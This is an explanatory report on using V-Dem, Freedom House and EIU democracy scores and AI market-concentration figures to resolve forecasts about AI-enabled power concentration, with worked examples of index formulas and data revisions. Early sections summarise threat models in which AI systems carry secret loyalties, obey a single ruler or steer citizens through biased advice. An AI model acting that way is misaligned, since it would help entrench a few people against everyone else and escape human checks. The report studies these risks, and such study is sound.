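# Using democracy indices and market concentration metrics to resolve questions about AI and the concentration of power

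## What questions about AI and power ask, and why they borrow existing measures

AI-enabled power concentration is a large shift of political or economic control to a small group of people, firms or governments, made possible by artificial intelligence. People concerned about it worry most about entrenchment, the point at which elections, courts, competitors and newcomers can no longer take that power away. Forecasters try to estimate the probability of such outcomes, but they need published evidence that will later show whether the outcome occurred, and no established yearly measure of AI-enabled power concentration exists. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark on the subject, measures how much a language model helps users who want to shift power, not whether power has shifted. Question writers therefore borrow scores from democracy indices and economic figures on market share and the ownership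 of chips and data centers.

### What people fear

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) shows how much someone would have to establish to resolve a question on this subject. It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way over the resistance of others. It then defines extreme concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A dictatorship or monopoly in which AI played no part falls outside the definition, however much harm it does. Permanence is also hard to establish. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment without an explanation of why the usual means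 of correction fail.

Power is dispersed today partly because large undertakings need many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Any of them can refuse, leak, strike or quit, and this check on power disappears if AI systems do the work instead.

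The most dramatic route involves a head of state. Rulers have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could desert them, but AI systems trained to obey one person would not. The profile also considers hidden variants, in which a developer builds secret loyalties into the systems it sells to a government, or an attacker hacks them. Partial automation could be enough, because a small force can win if the rest of the army stands aside. In 1967, for example, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. But mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and armies tend to buy new technology slowly. Rose Hadshar, the profile's author and a researcher at the institute Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she worries more about slow adoption followed by a sudden rush than about a steady pace, because a slow-moving army has had little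 practice in vetting new systems.

A company could also grow too large for its rivals and regulators to restrain. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world output. But payment for human labor makes up around half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, and a developer with a monopoly on AI that replaces workers could collect a good part of it. In the extreme version, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", one firm or country grows faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. To do so, it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. A milder version requires none of these conditions. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, so economic and political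 power reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, applies his argument to the inputs to AI.

In the slowest route, citizens gradually lose influence over the state without a coup or a monopolist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and people who mostly obey the law without force. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A state that got its taxes from AI companies and used AI systems to run its administration would be in a similar position. Its elections and oversight boards could remain in place but have less and less effect. In this account, control may pass to AI systems and leave no group of humans in charge, so gradual disempowerment overlaps with power concentration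 but is not the same thing.

Hadshar's scenario for the United States uses the same mechanism but puts a small group at the top. In it, people still vote, but party insiders pick the candidates using AI systems run by large technology companies, and those systems favor candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over state handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs control foreign policy, investment and much of what people read and believe. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that voters distrust AI companies and that groups who spent decades winning the vote would not give it up. Hadshar replied that voters might be busy with other causes, such as better handouts or rights for the AI systems they are dating, and that strikes would give people no leverage once machines do the work.

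The comparison with oil is the weakest part of this argument. Norway is rich in oil and democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions came first. Hadshar accepts this but says oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and roughly 70% of the Gulf states', and expects AI's share to be higher still. A handful of countries is too few to tell whether earlier institutions or a smaller share of oil revenue explains the difference. The argument also depends on AI that can do most human work. If progress had stopped in December 2025, when Qureshi recorded the interview, Hadshar would have worried only about moderate concentration. Even if the scenario is unlikely, it matters for choosing a measure, because in it the feared event has already happened while every visible democratic institution is still in place.

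### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities as forecasts. Each question has a headline, such as "Will X happen by 2030?", and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. They set a date and usually name a resolution source, the publication or dataset that determines the answer. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the question closes. Later, an administrator checks the source and enters the answer, and forecasters receive scores for their accuracy.

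Annulment, in the broad sense, means closing a question without an answer, so that no forecast on it counts. Metaculus uses two labels for this. A question resolves "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them, for instance because its writer assumed that a source would keep its method.

Question writers apply what Metaculus calls the Clairvoyance Test, after the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its criteria had come true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that does not easily pass. They suggest several narrower questions, including whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking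 by GDP and whether its public debt will rise above 200% of GDP. Metaculus also prefers a question on the US score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050 to "When will the United States collapse?".

Questions about gradual change almost have to use a yearly score and a threshold. Unlike a coup, the erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no date for newspapers to report, and two honest people could argue for years over whether it had happened. With a yearly score, the question can be resolved by checking whether the score has crossed the threshold. Existing scores are also quick to check, which matters because Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work.

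The alternative to using an existing measure is to let people judge. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named individuals who decide the answer. Gil (2021) points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that forecasters may then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the events themselves. But a trusted judge, unlike a dataset, can rule on what the question meant.

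A question's target is what it is really about, and its proxy is the published measure that stands in for the target. Gil retells the case of a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The launch took place, but the department declined to comment on such specifics, so the contract resolved No. Most proxies diverge less from their targets, and Gil accepts those that carry substantial information about them. Readers should still know whether a forecast concerns the target or the proxy, and Metaculus has its reviewers check that a question's headline claims neither more nor less than its resolution criteria. The headline "Will AI entrench an elite?" would fail that check if the criteria were about a democracy score.

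### The two families of measures

The political measures come mainly from three publishers. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg, scores countries every year using expert ratings. Its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) runs from 0 to 1 and combines elections with checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, publishes Freedom in the World, which labels countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of *The Economist*'s parent company, publishes a Democracy Index that scores countries from 0 to 10. All three measures are published regularly, cover most of the world and predate interest in using them to forecast the effects of AI.

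The economic measures include market shares, ownership of compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models), the number of leading developers, stock-market value and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. Stead and Hobbs cite figures showing that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Such figures measure AI much more directly than a democracy score does, but they measure politics less directly. They show who owns things, and linking ownership to control over public decisions requires an argument like Zingales's.

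Purpose-built measures might work better than democracy indices or market concentration metrics. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. But they propose these as future research, and questions cannot resolve on these measures until someone publishes the data.

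### Four tests for a borrowed measure

A borrowed measure has to move when power concentrates and stay still otherwise. This is hard even within economics. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed a network of AI organizations from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and the share of the top tenth both trended upward, which suggests rising concentration. But the effective number of players, which is derived from the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, also trended upward, which suggests falling concentration. Both can happen at once if many small organizations join the network. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) warns more generally that a measure of the largest players' holdings may show little about how power is distributed among the rest.

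The measure also has to be available in time. Democracy scores for a calendar year come out the following year, so anyone resolving a question about the end of 2035 must either wait until 2036 or use the score for 2034.

The number also has to stay fixed once published. Publishers revise old figures and change their methods, so a country's score for a given year can be below a threshold in one release and above it in the next. If the resolution criteria do not specify which release to use, the answer is unclear when the releases differ.

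Finally, the measure has to distinguish AI from other causes. That requires a judgment of what would have happened without AI, which neither a democracy score nor a market share provides. Elected leaders dismantled democracies, and companies built monopolies, long before language models existed. If an author drops "AI" from the headline and asks only whether the score will fall, the question resolves cleanly but is no longer about AI.

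### One question, three proxies

A clairvoyant would struggle to answer the question "Will AI entrench a small group in power by 2035?" for an imagined rich democracy, because "entrench", "small group" and "in power" are vague. An author could replace it with three other questions, using thresholds invented for this example. Will the country's LDI for 2035 be at least 0.10 lower than for 2026? Will one company own more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2035? Will a named tracker list fewer than three frontier developers (companies whose models are among the most capable) at the end of 2035?

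Suppose that Hadshar's scenario comes true. Elections take place on schedule, nobody tampers with the count, courts still sit, and newspapers print what they like. But five executives of one AI company make every important decision, and nobody can remove them. The tracker ran out of money in 2033, and the criteria included no replacement. Suppose instead that generals use ordinary soldiers to cancel the elections in 2031, while AI companies compete fiercely and play no part in the coup.

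| Question | Elections continue but decide little | Ordinary military coup |
|---|---|---|
| LDI down by at least 0.10? | No (0.80 to 0.77) | Yes (0.80 to 0.25) |
| One company owns over half of AI compute? | Yes (55%) | No (20%) |
| Fewer than three frontier developers? | Annulled | No (eight) |
| The original question | Yes | No |

The democracy score gives the wrong answer both times. The compute question gets both right, but only because the dominant company in the example is also the one that rules. The question would also resolve Yes if a company held 55% of the world's compute but obeyed its regulators.

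The democracy indices' experts rate how institutions work in practice, so elections without substance do not usually fool them, which is a fair objection to the 0.77. Russia holds elections, and all three publishers still place it among the world's autocracies. But in Russia experts can see jailed opponents, banned candidates and closed newspapers, and Hadshar's scenario has none of these. The score would fall only if country experts noticed that decisions had moved elsewhere and the questionnaire had a place to record it. They might not notice, because they would be reading the same filtered news as everyone else. 80,000 Hours expects powerful actors to obscure what they are doing and people to rely increasingly on AI advisers that may favor the companies behind them.

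Gil suggests forecasting several proxies together, though this takes more of forecasters' attention. That would help a little in the imagined country, because a steady democracy score alongside one company holding most of the world's compute is unusual enough to make a reader look closer. But the two measures together are equally consistent with a hollowed-out democracy and a well-regulated monopolist, and adding the company's stock-market value would not show which one the country has.

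## How V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU produce their scores

Democracy scores combine many judgments by people who know a country. Each person marks, on a short scale, things like how freely journalists work or how honestly officials count votes. V-Dem collects separate marks from several outside experts and combines them with a statistical model. At Freedom House, analysts propose marks and then settle them in discussion with reviewers. The EIU uses a simple scoring sheet that mixes expert judgment with opinion surveys. These procedures determine how far a score can move in a year and how soon a change appears in it, so forecasters need to know them.

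### From expert ratings to a V-Dem indicator

V-Dem breaks democracy down into hundreds of narrow questions, which it calls indicators. One is whether a country is free from political killings. The five possible answers run from 0 (killings are systematic, and top leaders typically approve them) to 4 (there are none). Nobody can look up the answer, partly because governments that kill their opponents try to hide it, so V-Dem looks for at least five experts to answer each question. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 for each country and group of questions in the latest round. Most are academics, and V-Dem aims for at least three in five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country. They work independently, and V-Dem keeps their names secret.

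A plain average of their marks could mislead, because experts use the scale differently. One may choose "mostly respected" where another, with the same facts, chooses "somewhat respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, therefore treat each mark as imperfect evidence about a hidden value, the country's true position on a continuous scale that usually runs from about −5 to 5. In their model, an expert first forms an impression of that value:

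perceived value = true value + error

The expert then turns the impression into a mark, using personal cut-off points, or thresholds. The probability that a given expert chooses mark *k* is:

Pr(mark = *k*) = F((upper − true value) / σ) − F((lower − true value) / σ)

Here "lower" and "upper" are the expert's own thresholds on either side of mark *k*, and σ is the typical size of the expert's errors. F(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below x. The lowest mark has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one.

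Suppose that a strict expert and a lenient expert both perceive a value of 0.8. The strict expert marks the country 2, the score he gives to anything between 0.0 and 1.0. The lenient expert marks it 3, the score she gives to anything between 0.6 and 1.6. The marks differ and average 2.5, but a model with good estimates of the experts' thresholds can treat them as agreement. Only perceived values between 0.6 and 1.0 fit both marks, a narrower range than either mark gives alone.

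In the equation, a less reliable expert has a larger σ and gives more varied marks to the same country. If the true value is 0.8 and the strict expert's σ is 0.5, the probability of a 2 is F(0.4) − F(−1.6), or about 60%. The lenient expert, with the same σ, is equally likely to give a 3. If the strict expert's σ were 2, the probability of a 2 would fall to about 20%. The model estimates each expert's reliability from how well the expert's marks fit everyone else's, and it gives less reliable experts less weight.

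Estimating thresholds requires experts to rate the same things. Experts on one country usually rate many of the same years, so the model can compare them easily. Comparing experts on different countries is harder, because a strict expert on a free country and a lenient expert on a less free one can give identical marks. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to do bridge coding, which means rating a second country over a long period. About 600 experts, 12% of the total, have done so. V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries without names or dates. If one expert gives a vignette a 2 and another gives it a 3, the difference cannot come from the country, so it is evidence about their thresholds.

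Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they still have too few overlapping ratings to rule out problems in comparing countries. Where few ratings overlap, the model's estimates stay close to the average of the raw ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence. Questions about change within one country can therefore be resolved more reliably than questions about whether Country A scores higher than Country B. Even within a country, a score can change because an expert has left. In its 2025 codebook, V-Dem strongly advises against using estimates based on three or fewer ratings.

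The model produces a range of plausible values for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the middle value as its best estimate, along with a 68% credible interval, the narrowest range that contains 68% of the plausible values. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few of them have rated the country. The model counts a stretch of years in which no expert changes a mark as one observation. Otherwise, sixty years of identical top marks for a Nordic country would count as sixty separate confirmations that its experts are reliable.

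### From indicators to the EDI and the LDI

V-Dem groups related indicators into components that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five: elected officials, the share of adults with the vote, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression. Half of the EDI is a weighted average of these components, and the other half is their product. In the average, the last three components count for a quarter each and the first two for an eighth each. V-Dem uses both methods because it sees merit in two opposing views of democracy. The average lets a free press partly make up for flawed elections, while the product is zero if any component is zero.

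A country might score 1 for elected officials and for the right to vote, 0.9 for clean elections and for freedom of association, and 0.8 for freedom of expression. Its weighted average is 0.90 and its product is 0.65, so its EDI is 0.77. If press censorship then lowers the expression score to 0.6, the EDI falls to 0.67.

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component, the plain average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The formula in version 16 of the dataset, released in March 2026, is:

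LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × liberal component + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × liberal component

Coppedge and colleagues chose an exponent of about 1.585 so that a country with a perfect liberal component and an EDI of 0.5, roughly the minimum for an electoral democracy, would have an LDI of exactly 0.5.

With an EDI of 0.80 and a liberal component of 0.90, EDI^1.585 is about 0.70, and the LDI is about 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.32, or 0.72 when the terms are summed before rounding. The imagined question in the previous section required the LDI to fall by at least 0.10. If this country's EDI stayed the same, its liberal component would have to fall by about 0.17. If the courts and civil liberties held steady too, legislative constraints alone would have to fall by 0.50, half the scale. A fall of 0.10 therefore tends to reflect broad damage, and the weakening of one institution will rarely be enough to cause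 it.

### Freedom House's marks out of 100

Freedom House uses 25 indicators, each scored from 0 to 4. Ten cover political rights (up to 40 points) and fifteen cover civil liberties (up to 60), for a maximum total of 100. An additional question can subtract up to four points if a government or occupying power is deliberately changing the ethnic makeup of a territory.

At Freedom House, an analyst drafts a report on the country and proposes a score for each indicator. Staff and outside advisers then compare the proposals in review meetings, usually region by region, and agree on final scores. Unlike V-Dem, which measures how much its experts disagree, Freedom House settles disagreements in these meetings and publishes a single number with no margin of error. This makes a question easy to resolve, but forecasters can't tell how close the decision was.

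Freedom House reviewers start from the previous year's marks and usually change one only if something during the year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media. This keeps scores from drifting for no reason, but it also makes gradual erosion harder to register, because there may be no single year with an event that clearly justifies a lower mark. Reviewers do sometimes lower a mark for gradual change, but forecasters can expect such a decline to appear late and in whole points.

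### The EIU's 60 indicators

The EIU's Democracy Index has 60 indicators in five categories. Most are yes-or-no questions scored 1 or 0, and many allow 0.5 for an answer in between. Experts answer most of the questions, but some answers come from opinion surveys, especially in the categories on participation and political culture. The EIU adds up the points in each category, converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 10, and averages the five category scores.

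The categories count equally, so an indicator affects the total more when its category has fewer indicators. In a category with *n* indicators, a half-point change in one indicator changes the category score by 0.5/*n* × 10, or 5/*n*. The total is the average of the five category scores, so it changes by 1/*n*.

| Category | Indicators | Effect of half a mark on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 0.08 |
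| Functioning of government | 14 | 0.07 |
| Political participation | 9 | 0.11 |
| Political culture | 8 | 0.13 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 0.06 |

Half a mark on political culture thus moves the total about twice as far as half a mark on civil liberties. Four indicators that the EIU considers critical can have a larger effect, because a low mark on them also triggers a deduction from the category score. One is whether national elections are free and fair. If its mark drops from 1 to 0.5, the country's total falls by 0.08 from the lower mark and another 0.10 from the deduction, or 0.18 in all.

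The EIU publishes totals to two decimal places, which makes them look more precise than the marks they are based on. If a question asks whether a country at 7.05 will fall below 7.00, one expert lowering the score on any of the 60 indicators by half a mark is enough to take it below 7.00.

### Where a hidden takeover could lower the score

Experts who noticed the hidden takeover in Rose Hadshar's scenario would need an indicator to record it. The LDI's indicators are mostly about the state, such as whether officials obey the courts, whether the legislature investigates the executive, and whether the government censors the media (V-Dem, 2026). None directly measures whether private companies control the government. V-Dem does ask how far political power depends on wealth and social class, but it uses the answer in its Egalitarian Democracy Index instead. A question author worried about rule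 by a rich few might do better with that index, or with the single indicator, than with the LDI.

Freedom House comes closer, with one indicator on whether elected officials determine the government's policies and another on whether forces outside politics dominate people's political choices. The EIU has an indicator on whether powerful domestic groups, including economic ones, hold significant political power alongside democratic institutions.

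However, these indicators carry little weight. If Freedom House's reviewers fully recognized the takeover and cut both marks from 4 to 0, the country would lose 8 points out of 100. If the EIU's experts cut their mark from 1 to 0, the country would lose 0.14 points out of 10. The scores would fall further only if the experts also marked down elections, oversight or civil liberties, which still seem to work in this scenario.

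### How long a change takes to appear

All three publishers generally release each year's scores between February and April of the following year. V-Dem has released its dataset every March since 2020. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026), a popular chart of V-Dem's scores, included the 2025 figures by March 17, 2026, and its next update is due in March 2027.

The delay between an event and a score that covers it depends mostly on when in the year the event happens. Forecasters wait 13 to 15 months if a government shuts down the courts in mid-January, but only two to four months if it does so in mid-December.

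Some publishers name an edition after the year it covers, and others after the year it appears. The August 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) draws on the EIU's Democracy Index 2025 and Freedom House's Freedom in the World 2026, which both describe 2025. Criteria that refer to "the 2026 score" are ambiguous unless they state which year the score must describe.

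V-Dem's experts can date a change within the year, and according to the codebook the yearly LDI and EDI are averages across the days of the year. In the military coup imagined in the previous section, a country's LDI falls from 0.80 to 0.25. If the coup happened on December 1 and the experts dated the change to that day, the country would spend 11 months at 0.80 and one at 0.25, for a yearly average of 0.75. A question that required a fall of at least 0.10 would resolve No for the year of the coup. The full drop would appear only in the next year's score, published about 15 months after the coup.

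This arithmetic does not apply in every case. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that experts often enter only one value for the year, dated December 31 by default. V-Dem's statement on the release of version 16 describes the scores as reporting the situation on December 31, although the codebook describes a daily average. Authors who care about a particular date can use V-Dem's country-date dataset, which keeps changes within a year separate. Otherwise, they should at least allow for the possibility that a December event will barely move that year's score.

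### The US score for 2025

V-Dem scores the United States at 0.75 on its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. The 0.18 drop was about three times the next-largest that year and the largest for the United States since 1789. Of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores over that period, only 36 were down by more from the previous year. The US score on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) also fell, from 0.84 to 0.74.

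The 68% interval for the 2025 LDI is 0.51 to 0.62. Even its upper end is well below the 2024 estimate, so ordinary disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the decline. The exact level is much less certain. A question asking whether the 2025 score would be below 0.60 would have resolved Yes on the best estimate of 0.57, but if the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a 30% chance that the true value is above 0.60. Resolution criteria therefore need to name the best estimate as the value to use.

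*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found the worst damage in legislative constraints on the executive, whose score fell by a third in one year. But weaker checks on the president explain only part of the decline in the LDI. V-Dem's formula and rounded scores imply a liberal component of about 0.89 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025. The LDI would have been about 0.66 if only that component had fallen and about 0.65 if only the EDI had, so the two declines contributed about equally. The EDI fell largely because experts gave lower scores for freedom of expression and the media, while their scores for elections changed little or not at all.

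Nord and colleagues write that the electoral components "remain stable – for now", but V-Dem's method made any other finding unlikely. Experts rate election-specific indicators, such as fraud and voter intimidation, only in years with a national election. In other years V-Dem repeats the previous ratings, so the US scores on these indicators for 2025 still reflect the 2024 elections. V-Dem points out that this limits how far the US could fall on the EDI in a single year.

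The limit can have a large effect. In the earlier example of a country with an EDI of 0.77, a fall in clean elections from 0.9 to 0.6 would lower the EDI to 0.63. If the government packed the election commission the year after a vote, most of that damage would not appear in the score until the next national election. In a country that votes every five years, a question about the fourth year after an election would resolve partly on ratings that were four years old. However, if a country stops having an elected government or legislature altogether, as after many coups, V-Dem sets its clean elections score to zero without waiting for another vote.

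The US midterms of November 2026 will end the freeze on election scores for one year, and experts will rate them for the dataset due in March 2027. In V-Dem's announcement of the 2026 report, Staffan Lindberg, the V-Dem Institute's founding director, said the country would "fall even further" if the election indicators also declined. The midterm ratings will carry over into the 2027 scores because no regular federal election takes place that year. An attempt in 2027 to rig the 2028 presidential election would therefore not affect the election indicators until the March 2029 release.

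## Revised scores and changed methods

When V-Dem publishes its first US score for 2026, due in March 2027, it will also publish a new US score for 2025. The new score may differ from the current 0.57, because V-Dem recalculates every past year with each release. The answer to a question about change between two years can therefore depend on which release each score comes from. Freedom House and the EIU generally don't revise old scores, so when a questionnaire changes partway through a series, scores from before and after the change are harder to compare.

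### Why V-Dem recalculates the past

*V-Dem Dataset v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why old scores change: experts add ratings for the newest year, they may revise past ratings if they have found better information, some experts leave and others replace them, and V-Dem adds countries and extends its series. For each indicator, V-Dem fits its measurement model to the ratings from all countries and years at once, so new ratings for one country can slightly shift the scores of others.

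A score for a past year can change even if nobody has changed a rating for that year. The lenient expert in the previous section gave a 3 to anything she perceived as between 0.6 and 1.6. Suppose she rates some new vignettes, and her ratings suggest that her 3s start at 0.4. The model will now treat every 3 she has given as evidence for a slightly lower value, including the 3 she gave her country for 2015, so the country's score for 2015 may fall.

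V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* for version 14, released in March 2024, add two smaller causes. V-Dem corrects factual data, which can change an index. It also computes its estimates by random simulation, so they can "jump around slightly" from one release to the next. For 32 variables in that version, the simulation did not readily converge on stable estimates. These included the score for equality before the law and individual liberty, which is part of the LDI.

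Coppedge and colleagues tell users not to compare index values across versions, warning that such comparisons can mislead. Nord and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2026 report that recalculation corrects the scores in earlier reports. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2025) included the same footnote in *Democracy Report 2025*. A reader who takes a number from a table could easily miss these footnotes.

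### How far the scores have moved

V-Dem first published the US score for 2023 in version 14, and V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2024* (2024) gave it as 0.77. A year later, version 15 put the score for 2024 at 0.75. Version 16 still has 0.75 for 2024 but now has 0.79 for 2023. The decline from 2023 to 2024 was therefore 0.02 as first published and is 0.04 in version 16. A question asking whether the US score would fall by at least 0.03 between those years would resolve No on the first-published figures and Yes on version 16.

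Both figures for 2023 are in circulation. In a *Science News* article, *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*, Gupta (2024) reported that the US score had dropped from 0.85 in 2015 to 0.77 in 2023. She wrote before the November 2024 election, when version 14 was the only release with a score for 2023, and her figures for Britain (0.77) and Canada (0.76) also match that version. The article was correct when it appeared, but anyone who now used its figure as a baseline for a version 16 score would be mixing two versions.

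A revision of 0.02 is small for V-Dem's usual purposes. The standard deviation of the 2023 score, a measure of its typical error, was 0.052 in version 14, so the revised score is well within the original margin of error. The revision matters little to researchers who report that margin, but it can reverse the answer to a question that depends on whether the score crosses a threshold, with no allowance for error.

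Coppedge and colleagues suggest comparing a score with others in the same index, for example by rank, but ranks also change between versions. The 2025 report ranked the United States 24th in the world for 2024, while the 2026 report ranked it 20th for the same year. Its rounded score was 0.75 in both. In the 2025 table, the seven countries ranked 20th to 26th all scored between 0.74 and 0.76, so small revisions to a few countries' scores can move another country several places.

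The tables in successive reports invite exactly the comparison that V-Dem warns against. Here are four countries' scores as first published:

| Country | 2023 (version 14) | 2024 (version 15) | 2025 (version 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| United Kingdom | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Canada | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Italy | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Britain and Italy each seem to have lost 0.06 between 2024 and 2025. Some of that drop is probably real, since the 2026 report adds both to its list of countries in decline. But the table doesn't separate the change that happened in 2025 from revisions to the 2024 scores. Within version 16, the change from 2024 to 2025 was statistically significant in only four of 179 countries.

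Revisions also affect counts of countries. V-Dem's 2022 report put the peak number of liberal democracies at 42, in 2012. The 2023 report put it at 44, in 2009, according to Democracy Without Borders.

### One question under three rules

One example is the question "Will the US LDI fall by at least 0.05 between 2023 and 2027?" V-Dem should publish its first score for 2027 in March 2028, probably in version 18. The question's author could choose among three rules for comparing the two years.

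Under a first-published rule, each year's score comes from the release in which it first appeared. The baseline is 0.77, from version 14, and the question resolves Yes if the 2027 score is 0.72 or lower.

Under a same-version rule, both scores come from version 18 of the V-Dem dataset. Nobody knows the 2023 baseline yet, because V-Dem will have recalculated it twice more by the time it releases that version.

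Under a fixed-baseline rule, the author writes the baseline score into the question. Someone writing in late 2026 would probably copy 0.79 from version 16, so a 2027 score of 0.74 would be low enough to meet the question's threshold. Someone writing in 2024 would have copied 0.77, which gives the same answer as the first-published rule.

The table applies the rules to four invented outcomes, with the size of the fall in brackets.

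| 2023 score in version 18 | 2027 score in version 18 | First-published | Same-version | Fixed baseline of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.57 | Yes (0.20) | Yes (0.22) | Yes (0.22) |
| 0.79 | 0.73 | No (0.04) | Yes (0.06) | Yes (0.06) |
| 0.76 | 0.73 | No (0.04) | No (0.03) | Yes (0.06) |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | Yes (0.06) | No (0.04) | Yes (0.08) |

Both rules give the same answer when the change is large. The US score for 2025 is 0.57, so they will probably give the same answer to this question unless the country regains most of what it lost. The choice of rule matters much more for a question about a small change, such as "Will the US score for 2026 be lower than for 2025?" Suppose that version 17 gives 0.56 for 2026 and revises 2025 to 0.55. The question then resolves yes under the first-published rule, because 0.56 is below 0.57, but no under the same-version rule, because 0.56 is above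 0.55.

The same-version rule is the best choice for questions about change. If a new version raises or lowers a country's whole series by 0.02, the shift cancels out when both scores come from that version. Under the other two rules, the shift counts as a change in the country. Michael Coppedge, one of V-Dem's principal investigators, told Gupta that the data are "very good for tracking changes within countries over time". That strength depends on comparing scores from the same version.

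The drawback is that forecasters have to predict any revision to the baseline as well as events. With a fixed baseline, they know the exact score that would resolve the question Yes. A question writer who cares most about having a known threshold can instead ask about a level, such as whether the 2027 score will be below 0.60 in the first release that includes it. This question needs no baseline, but a shift in the whole series could still affect how it resolves.

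### Changes of method at the three indices

V-Dem has added many indicators over the years, and its archive lists 500 in version 14 and 531 in version 15. Most additions do not affect the LDI, which used 71 indicators in both versions. If V-Dem changed the LDI's formula, it could apply the new one to every year back to 1789, because it rebuilds the dataset anyway. A question that used the same-version rule would still compare scores calculated the same way, though they might not measure quite what the question's author intended.

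Freedom House, by contrast, has a policy of not revising earlier scores when its method changes. It reviews its questionnaire from time to time and phases in any changes. The three rules therefore nearly always give the same answer for a Freedom House score, and an author can safely write last year's number into a question. However, a change of method can look like a change in a country. Until the late 2010s, for example, Freedom House could award up to four extra points to a traditional monarchy that had no parties or elections but consulted its people. When Freedom House dropped this question, a monarchy that had been receiving the extra points would have lost them even if its government had done nothing different.

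The EIU has used 60 indicators since its first Democracy Index in 2006, and it carries old totals forward into each new edition. But experts can apply the same questionnaire to circumstances its designers did not foresee. For 2020, the EIU lowered many countries' scores because governments had restricted movement and gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. France fell from 8.12 to 7.99, so a question about whether it would drop below 8.00 would have resolved Yes, largely because of how the EIU chose to treat lockdowns. That choice was defensible, since lockdowns did restrict freedom, but even a forecaster who had read the questionnaire closely could not have been sure of it in advance.

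V-Dem may revise its old scores, while new scores from Freedom House or the EIU may mean something slightly different from earlier ones. Neither problem is likely to be large over one or two years. Someone writing a question about 2035 should assume that at least one of the three publishers will have made a change that matters.

### How economists keep old figures

Economists have dealt with revised statistics for much longer. They call each dated release of a series a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive called ALFRED, where users can pick a past date and see the figures available that day. The Philadelphia Fed maintains a similar collection for research.

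Revisions can be large. In January 2009, the US government estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011, its estimate for the same quarter was 8.9%. A question about whether output would shrink at a rate of more than 5% would have resolved No on the first estimate and Yes on the later one. Economic questions therefore often specify the first, or "advance", estimate.

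V-Dem's archive serves the same purpose. Users can still download old versions of the dataset, the earliest from outside archives, so an administrator in 2036 could look up the score forecasters saw in 2026. The archive is less convenient than ALFRED because users have to open each version separately and line up the numbers by hand.

Statistical agencies revise output estimates mostly because they have received more complete records for the quarter in question. V-Dem sometimes revises a score for a similar reason, when an expert corrects an old rating. But it also re-estimates the scale on which it places every country, and that part of a revision may contain no new information about the country. Later estimates of output are usually better than earlier ones. This may also be true of V-Dem scores, but forecasters have less reason to treat a revised score as the correct one.

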